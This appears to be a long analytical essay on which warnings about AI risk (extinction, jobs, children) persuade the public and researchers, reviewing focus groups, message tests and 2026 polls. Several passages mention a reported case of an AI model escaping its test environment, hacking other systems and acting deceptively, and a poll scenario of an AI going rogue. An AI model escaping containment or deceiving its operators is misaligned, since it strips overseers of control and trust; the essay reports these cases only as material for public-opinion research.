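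Johanna's experiment showed a similar pattern. The frightening article increased support for a regulator even though it covered only the risks, and people who felt more afraid were more supportive. But the hopeful article increased support at least as much, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would work and found the article more credible. The interviews that argued for a pause fit the same explanation, since their viewers ended up most in favour of one.

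This is suggestive but not proof. Johanna randomly assigned the articles people read, but not their confidence in regulation, and people who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to say that it works. The interviews may have raised support for a pause just by arguing for it. To separate the effect of fear from the effect of the remedy, researchers would need to test four versions of one message, with or without the line that everyone could die, and with or without an explanation of how the tests would prevent it. If Witte is right, the line about death should add more support when the message includes the explanation.

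In Witte's account, people first have to believe in the danger, and some audiences don't. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The first round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

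For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The case is known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they stopped treating catastrophe as implausible fearmongering. The story may not have caused that change, because the rounds had no control group and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, such as by openly admitting that the danger sounds like Hollywood. But a real incident is the most obvious answer to people who say that AI isn't a threat yet.

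News of such incidents may have had a wider effect. The Existential Risk Observatory has regularly surveyed about 300 Americans, asking them to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025, and then to 34% in 2026 after a summer of heavily reported cases of AI systems acting out of control. These surveys can't separate the effects of the incidents, better AI and advocates' warnings about both.

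Focus group participants also had doubts about the proposed remedy. Conservatives accepted specific measures, such as a way to shut AI off in a crisis, more readily than "more regulation", because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals liked the measures but expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. People with that doubt may need to hear who would run the tests and what would happen to a company that failed them, more than they need another warning.

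Many people may support such measures without the warning. In the first round, participants backed all six policies that Engagious put to them whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The warning can add few supporters to a law that is already this popular, so its main use would be to make people care enough to vote or write to a legislator. The evidence that it does so is only suggestive. Johanna found slightly stronger intentions to read and talk about the risks, and the Existential Risk Observatory's participants said they were more likely to vote in a referendum on a pause, by as much as 1.5 points out of 10 after the CNN interview and Yudkowsky's essay. Neither study checked what people did afterwards.

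## Do warnings of extinction work better or worse than warnings about jobs and children?

Warnings of extinction came last in the two studies that have directly compared them with warnings about harms such as lost jobs and harm to children. That is a poor result for anyone planning a mass campaign around extinction. Advocates who want people to write to a legislator could instead say that AI will take people's jobs, or that chatbots are harming teenagers. But the studies mostly measured which warnings people prefer, and they can't show whether worry about jobs or children leads to laws that would prevent a catastrophe.

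### Eighteen messages on six themes

Campaigners often cite *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors. The four work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the Seismic Foundation as "a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety".

In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They were testing which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote.

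They used a method called best–worst scaling, or MaxDiff. People see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. Here each person answered 15 questions with four randomly chosen messages in each, so every message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its worst picks from its best picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose people see a message 200 times, pick it as best 40 times and pick it as worst 90 times:

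(40 − 90) / 200 = −0.25

The other 70 times, they didn't pick it. Scores range from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to +1, for one always picked as best. On an ordinary rating scale, many people give every worthy-sounding message a high mark. Best–worst scaling prevents this by making them choose between messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best, and existential risk scored lowest. The mental health theme's average would have been zero without one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real". Existential risk had only three messages, so a badly chosen one could have lowered its score too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally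 mattered more than its style.

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That is slightly better than its description in the abstract as the weakest theme "across all demographics", which campaigners have repeated. Younger people were also less negative about longtermism in Rethink Priorities' studies, so students may be a somewhat better audience for either message than the public as a whole. The clearest party difference was over warnings about weapons of mass destruction, which appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those warnings also involve death on a huge scale, so people weren't simply rejecting every message about catastrophe.

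It is less clear whether the messages that lost were about people alive today or humanity's long future. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the existential-risk messages as appeals about "diffuse or long-term threats" that lacked "immediate personal stakes". That sounds more like a warning about humanity's future than a warning that you and your family could die within ten years. The result therefore counts against existential risk as a theme, but it doesn't show whether the blunter warning would persuade people.

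It is also unclear whether the warnings about jobs and children did better because people were thinking of themselves. Respondents aged 65 and over with adult children reacted most strongly to both themes, though many must have been retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. Some of these respondents were probably worried about their children's careers, or about other people's children. If so, part of the present-harms framing's success was due to the next-generation framing.

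### What last place means

Every question in a best–worst test produces one best pick and one worst pick, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. Even if all 18 messages made people more willing to act, some would still get negative scores. The invented figures below show how the same scores could arise in two very different situations.

| Warning | Best–worst score | Would sign a petition, if every warning works | Would sign a petition, if extinction backfires |
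|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +0.20 | 34% | 34% |
| Children | +0.10 | 32% | 32% |
| Extinction | −0.30 | 28% | 18% |
| No warning | – | 22% | 22% |

Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include a group that read no message, so we can't tell whether the extinction warning persuaded people somewhat or not at all. Either way, an advocate with time for only one message should choose jobs. An advocate with time for several should include extinction only if it persuades people somewhat.

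Their test therefore doesn't establish that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", as they conclude, or that a movement built around catastrophic risk could be counterproductive, as they suggest. In the experiments with control groups, warnings of catastrophe raised people's estimates of the danger, and Johanna's frightening article also raised support for a regulator. These results are compatible with existential risk ranking last, since a warning can have some effect but less than the others.

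People may also be bad at predicting what would make them act. The warning about jobs ranked first, but in focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who finds the warning about jobs the most compelling of the four might therefore take a course rather than sign a petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were rare even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025. They then rose together with searches for "AI suicide", after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family sued over a chatbot's part in it. Interest in regulation thus rose more after his death than after the 2023 statement, which the heads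 of the leading AI companies had signed. The researchers call these data illustrative, however, and people who fear extinction may use other search terms.

That comparison sets a real event with a named victim against a sentence about humanity in general, so the result may reflect vividness more than the type of harm. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which people read several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only story that hadn't happened; the others came from news reports. A warning about extinction might therefore do better if it followed one family through the disaster, though the study didn't test such a story.

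### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, has run a trial closer to what advocates need. Its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to have separate groups read about different harms and to record whether people signed a petition or joined a campaign, as well as whether they said they would.

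*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder who wants campaigners to change their opening line, summarises a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, lost jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

If Social Change Lab kept to its plan, each person reacted to one harm without comparing it with the others, which makes this better evidence than a ranking. But the index is probably relative too, because its top score is exactly 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants across all groups signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure doesn't show how many signed after reading about extinction.

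The same theme did worst in the British and American studies, but different themes did best. Jobs came first in the American study but well behind the environment in the British one. The American study didn't test the environment as a theme, and the countries and methods also differed. Neither study supports a general rule that advocates should talk about jobs.

The founder sees the same pattern in protests and petitions. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, attracted about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, and the townspeople were asking their own officials for a decision those officials could make. The founder's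 explanation is that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. Extinction fails most of those conditions, however advocates describe it.

Another figure in the same post is less reliable. The founder says the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on the foundation's own survey, describe concern as steady at around 60%. So we can't conclude that years of warnings about extinction have made people less worried.

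### Moving an audience from jobs to catastrophe

Many campaigners don't want to choose between these warnings. They hope to open with harms that people already recognise and then introduce the larger danger. The consultancy Engagious built its focus groups in July and August 2026 around this idea, and its recommended script has four steps:

1. Begin with current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and the loss of privacy.
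2. Describe an emerging problem, using the real case of the model that escaped its test environment.
3. Turn to future dangers, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or take control of others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Propose specific rules, such as government tests of AI systems, a duty to report incidents and a way to shut a system off in a crisis.

Engagious expected that a speaker who talked about current problems would gain enough credibility to raise catastrophic ones. This didn't work with conservatives, who took catastrophe seriously only in the second round, when the script included the real incident.

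This is a problem for the simplest version of the strategy, because someone who agrees that chatbots are bad for children has no particular reason to believe that AI could escape human control. The incident may have given them one, since it was a small example of what the speaker was warning about. Engagious never tried a script that opened with the incident and skipped jobs and children, so raising those first may add nothing.

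The choice of present harm matters too. The warning "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber, though they did worry about its effects on children's education. "AI is dehumanizing" worked much better, slightly more so with liberals. Some conservative men objected that if the United States restrains itself, nothing forces China to do the same, and warnings about jobs or children wouldn't answer that objection. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so advocates who expect the objection could propose one.

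### Warnings about jobs as a way to win votes

Political consultants have tested economic messages about AI on a much larger scale. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* draws on surveys up to March 2026 and experiments with more than 1,000 short videos. The firm found that videos using "AI-specific populism", which blames corporations and billionaires for the damage AI does to workers, raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics.

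Its sample script opens with the claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It then promises a guaranteed new job to anyone replaced by AI, income protection up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing, with corporations and billionaires paying. Health campaigners recommend this structure of a frightening threat followed by a remedy.

However, it has serious limits as evidence on AI risk. The outcome measured was support for a party, not concern about AI or support for safety rules. Viewers may have responded more to the healthcare than to the threat from AI. Someone could also agree completely with the video and still want AI companies to carry on as before, as long as they pay more tax.

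Blaming AI seems to make the danger of losing a job feel more real, which may be why it works. When Blue Rose Research asked Americans about the next year, 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose their job, and 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. The second figure should not be larger than the first, since AI is only one possible cause of job loss. Even more people, 79%, worried that AI would leave fewer jobs for young people starting work. As with the older respondents in the Seismic study, much of the concern about jobs was for other people.

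In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, attacked the research. It called the report a Democratic messaging document and also made several more specific complaints.

The strongest objection is to the script's claim about 75% of jobs. ITIF says that no credible research supports it and that Blue Rose Research was therefore "optimizing disinformation". This matters even to an advocate who cares only about results. If the message worked because of an exaggerated number, an honest version might work less well, and opponents can easily attack the exaggerated one.

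ITIF also objects to forced choices. One question asked whether government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or encourage innovation, even if companies profit while eliminating jobs. Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%. The wording does make that answer sound much kinder, so the margin shows little about how people would weigh an actual policy. This objection matters less for the video experiments, which measured how support changed after people watched.

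Two other complaints are weaker. ITIF says the pollsters primed people with talk of a "rigged" economy, but the phrases it quotes come from the report's introduction for readers. In the survey question, respondents could choose between a rigged America and a mostly fair one. ITIF also says the most balanced finding, 44% optimistic about AI's development and 41% pessimistic, represents how the public really feels. On the same page of the report, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. Answers vary so much with small changes in wording that neither figure can establish how the public feels.

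### Quotations without their authors

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, tried to find out which public figures' views on AI people share. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) removed the names from five quotations and asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed. Hiding the names matters because many people would otherwise judge the speaker, such as a senator or a pope, instead of the words.

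| Who said it | What the quotation claims | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate "moral discernment" | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against "the working man" and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Government should cut red tape so that American AI companies win | 35% |
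| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has made, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

None of the quotations mentions extinction, so the test doesn't show how warnings of extinction compare with warnings about jobs. It does suggest that a moral appeal can attract more agreement than an angry economic one. But hardly anyone could object to the statement that builders of AI should be conscientious, so it may not change anyone's mind or vote.

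Advocates of developing AI can also appeal to later generations. Andreessen describes developing it as an obligation "to our children, and to our future". Even with this appeal, nearly as many people disagreed with his claim as agreed with it.

Toscano and Stone also asked voters when AI companies should face major fines. About 70% supported fines if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% supported them for wrong answers to a student's homework. Voters weren't ranking these cases against each other, and a power cut is far less serious than extinction. Even so, when a loss of control was described as a specific accident with a company to blame, about as many voters supported fines as for a teenager's suicide.

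### Can worry about jobs and children prevent a catastrophe?

Warnings about present harms could build support for AI laws even if they don't change what people believe about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians will act against a rich industry only if voters care about AI, and that voters care most about what AI does to their work and families. The resulting laws could also cover larger dangers. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Worried parents and people who fear extinction could campaign for the same testing law.

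They compare this to environmental politics, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one cause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likewise credits climate campaigners with tying traffic pollution to the long-term danger. The founder who wrote about Social Change Lab's trial adds the case of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner linked partly to online content. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator wide powers over internet platforms, and the government later extended the law to AI chatbots.

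That law did expand well beyond the case that prompted it, but to cover more kinds of harmful content. Preventing an AI system from escaping its developers' control is a different task. A company could pass every test of how its chatbot talks to unhappy teenagers without anyone checking whether the model would deceive its operators. Later in the post, the founder admits that the step from narrow harms to rules for the most powerful AI is "unproven". Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that a campaign might stall at parental controls or age limits for chatbots, which could satisfy the public without making a catastrophe any less likely.

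Warning people about some harms can lead them to support the wrong remedy. If people mainly fear for their jobs, a government can respond with retraining and benefits. If they object to a data centre's noise and water use, the company can build it elsewhere. MacAskill's warning about animal advocates who talk only about health also applies here, because people who join for one reason may be content with a solution that ignores the other.

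Choosing warnings because they test well also raises a question of honesty. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who strongly disagrees with predictions of extinction, says in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely hold that fear. He objects to groups that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". Ng opposes these campaigns and has his own reasons to discredit them, but an undecided listener could easily feel the same. An advocate who took up jobs or children only because they scored well in a test has no good answer to this objection.

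Other campaigners still warn openly of extinction. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, lists it among the main talking points in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public", which the group hopes online video creators can help close. If Miotti is right, extinction may rank low partly because many people have never heard a good case that AI could cause it.

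All of these tests took place before September 2026, when a warning of extinction spread further than one would expect from the Seismic study. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported alarm in both parties within days. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's warning stood out from those of earlier departing researchers partly because colleagues still at the company publicly supported him.

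This episode may show that a blunt warning about everyone alive can hold the public's attention if the right person gives it. A reporter in another article for Fortune (2026) suggested instead that worries about jobs and data centres had made the public readier to listen. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also noted that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs and power bills long before extinction entered the mainstream. If so, concern about jobs prepared people for the extinction warning, which is the sequence Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, although no campaign arranged it. Researchers could test this explanation by giving people the same extinction warning either alone or after a passage about jobs, then asking both groups about the testing law.

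## Who believes AI could end humanity, and does the belief affect their priorities?

Before Coxon and Hubinger issued their warnings in September 2026, between a quarter and three quarters of Americans, depending on the poll, already agreed that AI might end humanity. Far fewer rank AI among their most important issues, and most of those who do don't expect extinction.

### Why the polls disagree

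The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The lowest comes from the American magazine The Argument, where Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

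Several other polls fall in between. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Public First poll for Politico that let people choose between degrees of risk. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a 2025 Yahoo News survey. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports answers to a question about technology in general.

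| Poll | Date and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Yahoo News | October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
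| YouGov | March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

One person could give very different-sounding answers to these questions without changing their mind. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned, tell Politico that the risk is moderate, and tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. Many Americans may hold similar views. In an earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

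The word "concern" is also ambiguous. Some people may report how worried they are, given how likely they think the disaster is, while others may report how bad it would be if it happened. Almost everyone should be concerned about extinction in the second sense.

But asking about "concern" rather than "likelihood" doesn't explain the whole spread. When YouGov asked about likelihood in 2023, 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, close to the share who said they were concerned about it that year. The Yahoo News and Argument polls both asked about likelihood, yet their results differ by 26 points. One sampled all adults and the other registered voters, and they may have offered different answer options. A fall in worry is a less likely explanation, since most evidence from this period suggests worry was growing.

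The difference may also partly reflect a real change in opinion, because The Argument polled before the September warnings and Quinnipiac and Politico polled after them.

People may also have different disasters in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments rather than AI that nobody can control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but a model could do that without threatening the species.

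Headlines often hide these distinctions. The 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) includes the 26% who told Politico that the risk was moderate. The other 37% called it significant or almost certain.

### Which groups are already convinced?

Liberals have become more worried than conservatives that AI could end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

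The polls don't show why liberals and conservatives moved apart, but most of the change was among liberals, who became much more worried. They may have come to distrust the companies that build AI, or the government that has declined to regulate them. Conservatives' concern hardly fell, though some may be following President Donald Trump, who has dismissed the warnings.

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The gap was larger in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question covered every kind of risk, so it can't show that Republicans are less worried about extinction in particular.

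Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research, found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI, averaged across 16 worries. Its whole demographic model explained only 8% of the variation between people. This seems to contradict these polls, but part of the disagreement disappears because even a clear party gap can explain little of the variation between individuals. If half the population were liberal and half conservative, a gap of 61% to 44% would explain only about 3% of the variation in who is concerned. A large poll would easily detect that gap, but an advocate still couldn't reliably predict from a stranger's vote whether that person fears extinction.

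Sex and education seem to matter even less. Clearer Thinking found that women were slightly more worried about AI in general. When Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in August 2024 to list the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, men were slightly more likely to mention AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Education made no clear difference. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK mentioned AI most often, but perhaps only because fewer of them used one of their three answers on climate change.

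There is less evidence about age. The Pew Research Center reports that concern among young adults has kept rising, but much of it is about jobs (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Politico's poll found concern about humanity's survival in every age group.

Concern rises more clearly with familiarity with AI. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% of all respondents were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Familiarity may not cause the concern, since frequent users are probably younger, and people who were already worried may read more about AI. In YouGov's March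 survey, people who had worked in the technology industry were about as likely as adults overall to be concerned that a technology would end the human race (43% and 41%).

Liberals and frequent AI users are the most likely to agree with a warning that AI could end humanity. Conservatives are less convinced, but most Trump voters don't reject the idea.

People who accept the danger may still not support the policies advocates want. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48% wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15% of adults saw the risk without supporting a pause. Independent safety standards are far more popular. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet them even if this slowed development. Only 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of adults, or about half of those who didn't say they were concerned, supported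 the standards.

### Why don't believers put AI first?

The Argument also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI among their top two issues.

These figures also show that the belief has little to do with the ranking. Of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction likely, and 25 of them didn't choose AI, which leaves 2 who did. Another 4 chose AI but didn't call extinction likely. So about 7% of believers put AI in their top two, compared with 5% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most people who gave AI priority must have had other reasons, such as jobs or data centres.

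Someone who ranks AI third out of twenty issues looks the same in this poll as someone who ranks it last, so the headline's claim that the other believers "don't care" is unfair. Pollsters get much higher figures when people can name more issues. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October found that 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

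Some people may not believe what they tell pollsters. In 2023, 25% of Americans told YouGov that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62% said the same about an act of God. If a quarter of the public will say this about aliens, the 27% who say it about AI may not believe it strongly.

People also mention AI less often when nobody suggests it. In Rethink Priorities' British survey, about 9% named AI as a likely cause of extinction without prompting, while about 17% had picked it from YouGov's list a year earlier. AI's share was lower even though Rethink's respondents gave more answers each and named climate change and pandemics more often than YouGov's did, though they named nuclear weapons less often. Rethink suggests that people may find the danger plausible only once someone mentions it. They may also think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly,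 in which case open questions underestimate how many people believe it.

SmarterArticles also points to people's behaviour. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence that people don't believe the warnings, because one person giving up a chatbot would do nothing to prevent extinction. Most people also don't seem to think the warnings are a trick. About half of respondents to Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, while 26% called the warnings marketing.

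Other people may believe in the danger but see nothing they can do about it. A survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette found that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over AI that was smarter than them at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

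Voting may seem pointless too. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in July which party they agreed with on AI policy, and 51% said neither. A voter who is frightened of AI but sees no difference between the candidates on it has a good reason to choose between them on health care. AI could therefore be a low priority in elections even if people haven't lost hope. Support for safety standards (86%) and opposition to building superintelligent AI (58% in Bryson Gillette's survey) suggest that the public hasn't given up. But people can support a rule without expecting it to work, and none of these polls asked about that.

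The Argument's analysts favour a third explanation, that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares the issue with abortion. Most Americans had opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but polls didn't show how much doing so would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis will make AI a priority.

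Attitudes to nearer effects of AI fit this explanation. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which AI already affects most. Quinnipiac found that 72% would oppose an AI data centre in their own community, and in a Gallup survey in October, 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. In an interview for the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the local interstate day and night, a clearer image than most people have of the end of humanity.

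Yet most people treat control of AI as important when they can rate it on its own. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Control ranks lower mainly when people have to choose between it and something they already pay for, such as groceries.

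Remoteness has the best support of the three explanations, but all the evidence for it is indirect, and all three could be true at once. A pollster could learn more by finding people who think extinction is likely and asking them when they expect it, whether anything could prevent it, and why they ranked other issues higher.

If remoteness is the main obstacle, the long-future framing will probably make the problem worse, because it places most of the loss centuries away. A warning about everyone alive feels more immediate only to listeners who expect the disaster in their own lifetimes. Hubinger's ten-year forecast addressed this point, so the polls that followed it are a rough but useful test.

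### Did the autumn's warnings change priorities?

The warnings coincided with more concern about extinction, but there is little evidence that they changed how people voted or what they wanted from Congress. The share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction rose by ten percentage points between December 2025 and the Existential Risk Observatory's latest survey in 2026. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. That question is about daily life, so people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

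Before the midterm elections on 3 November, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could sway the result. Polls of voters' priorities don't support this. A month after Coxon resigned, Pew reported that the economy was the top issue for voters (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Gallup's list was similar, with the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). When pollsters asked what the next Congress should work on, the answers focused on costs and Iran and had little to do with AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

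The election-day survey had similar results. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters chose the economy as the country's top issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including health care, immigration, the war and AI.

AI may still have risen among voters' priorities without getting near the top. The 35% in October's AP-NORC survey and the 6% in The Argument's June poll can't show a trend, because the first allowed many answers and the second only two. No pollster appears to have repeated The Argument's question since the warnings. Even a rise from 6% to 12% would not have shown up in the election coverage, although it would matter a great deal to a campaign for the testing law.

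## Which arguments reach AI researchers and people choosing a career?

The advocates who argued over longtermism in 2022 mostly wanted to reach groups much smaller than an electorate. They hoped to interest people already building AI systems in making them safe, and to recruit students who hadn't yet chosen a career.

Nanda thought a 1% chance of extinction in his lifetime was reason enough to consider such a career. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Kestin and Soares compare these researchers with their Harvard audience, which was far more worried. The survey set no deadline, so some researchers may have had later centuries in mind. Even so, plenty of them seem to believe the risk is above Nanda's threshold and still do other work.

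### What researchers liked reading in 2022

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) picked authors at random from the 2021 programmes of three leading machine learning (ML) conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 28 people went through the same eight introductions to AI safety, roughly three and a half hours of material, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

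| Overall rank | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Different ways of thinking about future AI systems |
| 2 | Vael Gates | What ML researchers think about the risks |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety |
| 4 | John Schulman | Common arguments and misconceptions |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | A short overview of the danger |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Current research directions |
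| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | How modern AI could become dangerously misaligned |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Existential risk from AI that seeks power |

Researchers preferred technical pieces aimed at people like themselves. The two pieces they liked least were popular with effective altruists and were probably the most direct about existential risk. In written comments, researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, and too much emphasis on existential risk or fears. They wanted empirical evidence and to hear from other AI researchers.

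Those complaints count against both framings, because the long-future argument requires researchers to accept some moral philosophy and the present-generation argument is meant to be frightening. But the eight pieces differed in author, content and length, so we can't tell from the ranking which framing researchers would mind less.

Gates and Burns also didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind. They posted the results on the forum LessWrong too, where readers of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* noticed that Steinhardt's winning posts hardly argue for existential risk. Two readers guessed what effect the materials would have, but neither had data. One guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment, the study of how to make AI pursue what people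 intend, is a real field. The other thought an uncontroversial introduction might get researchers thinking about the subject and make them more receptive to the argument about extinction a year later.

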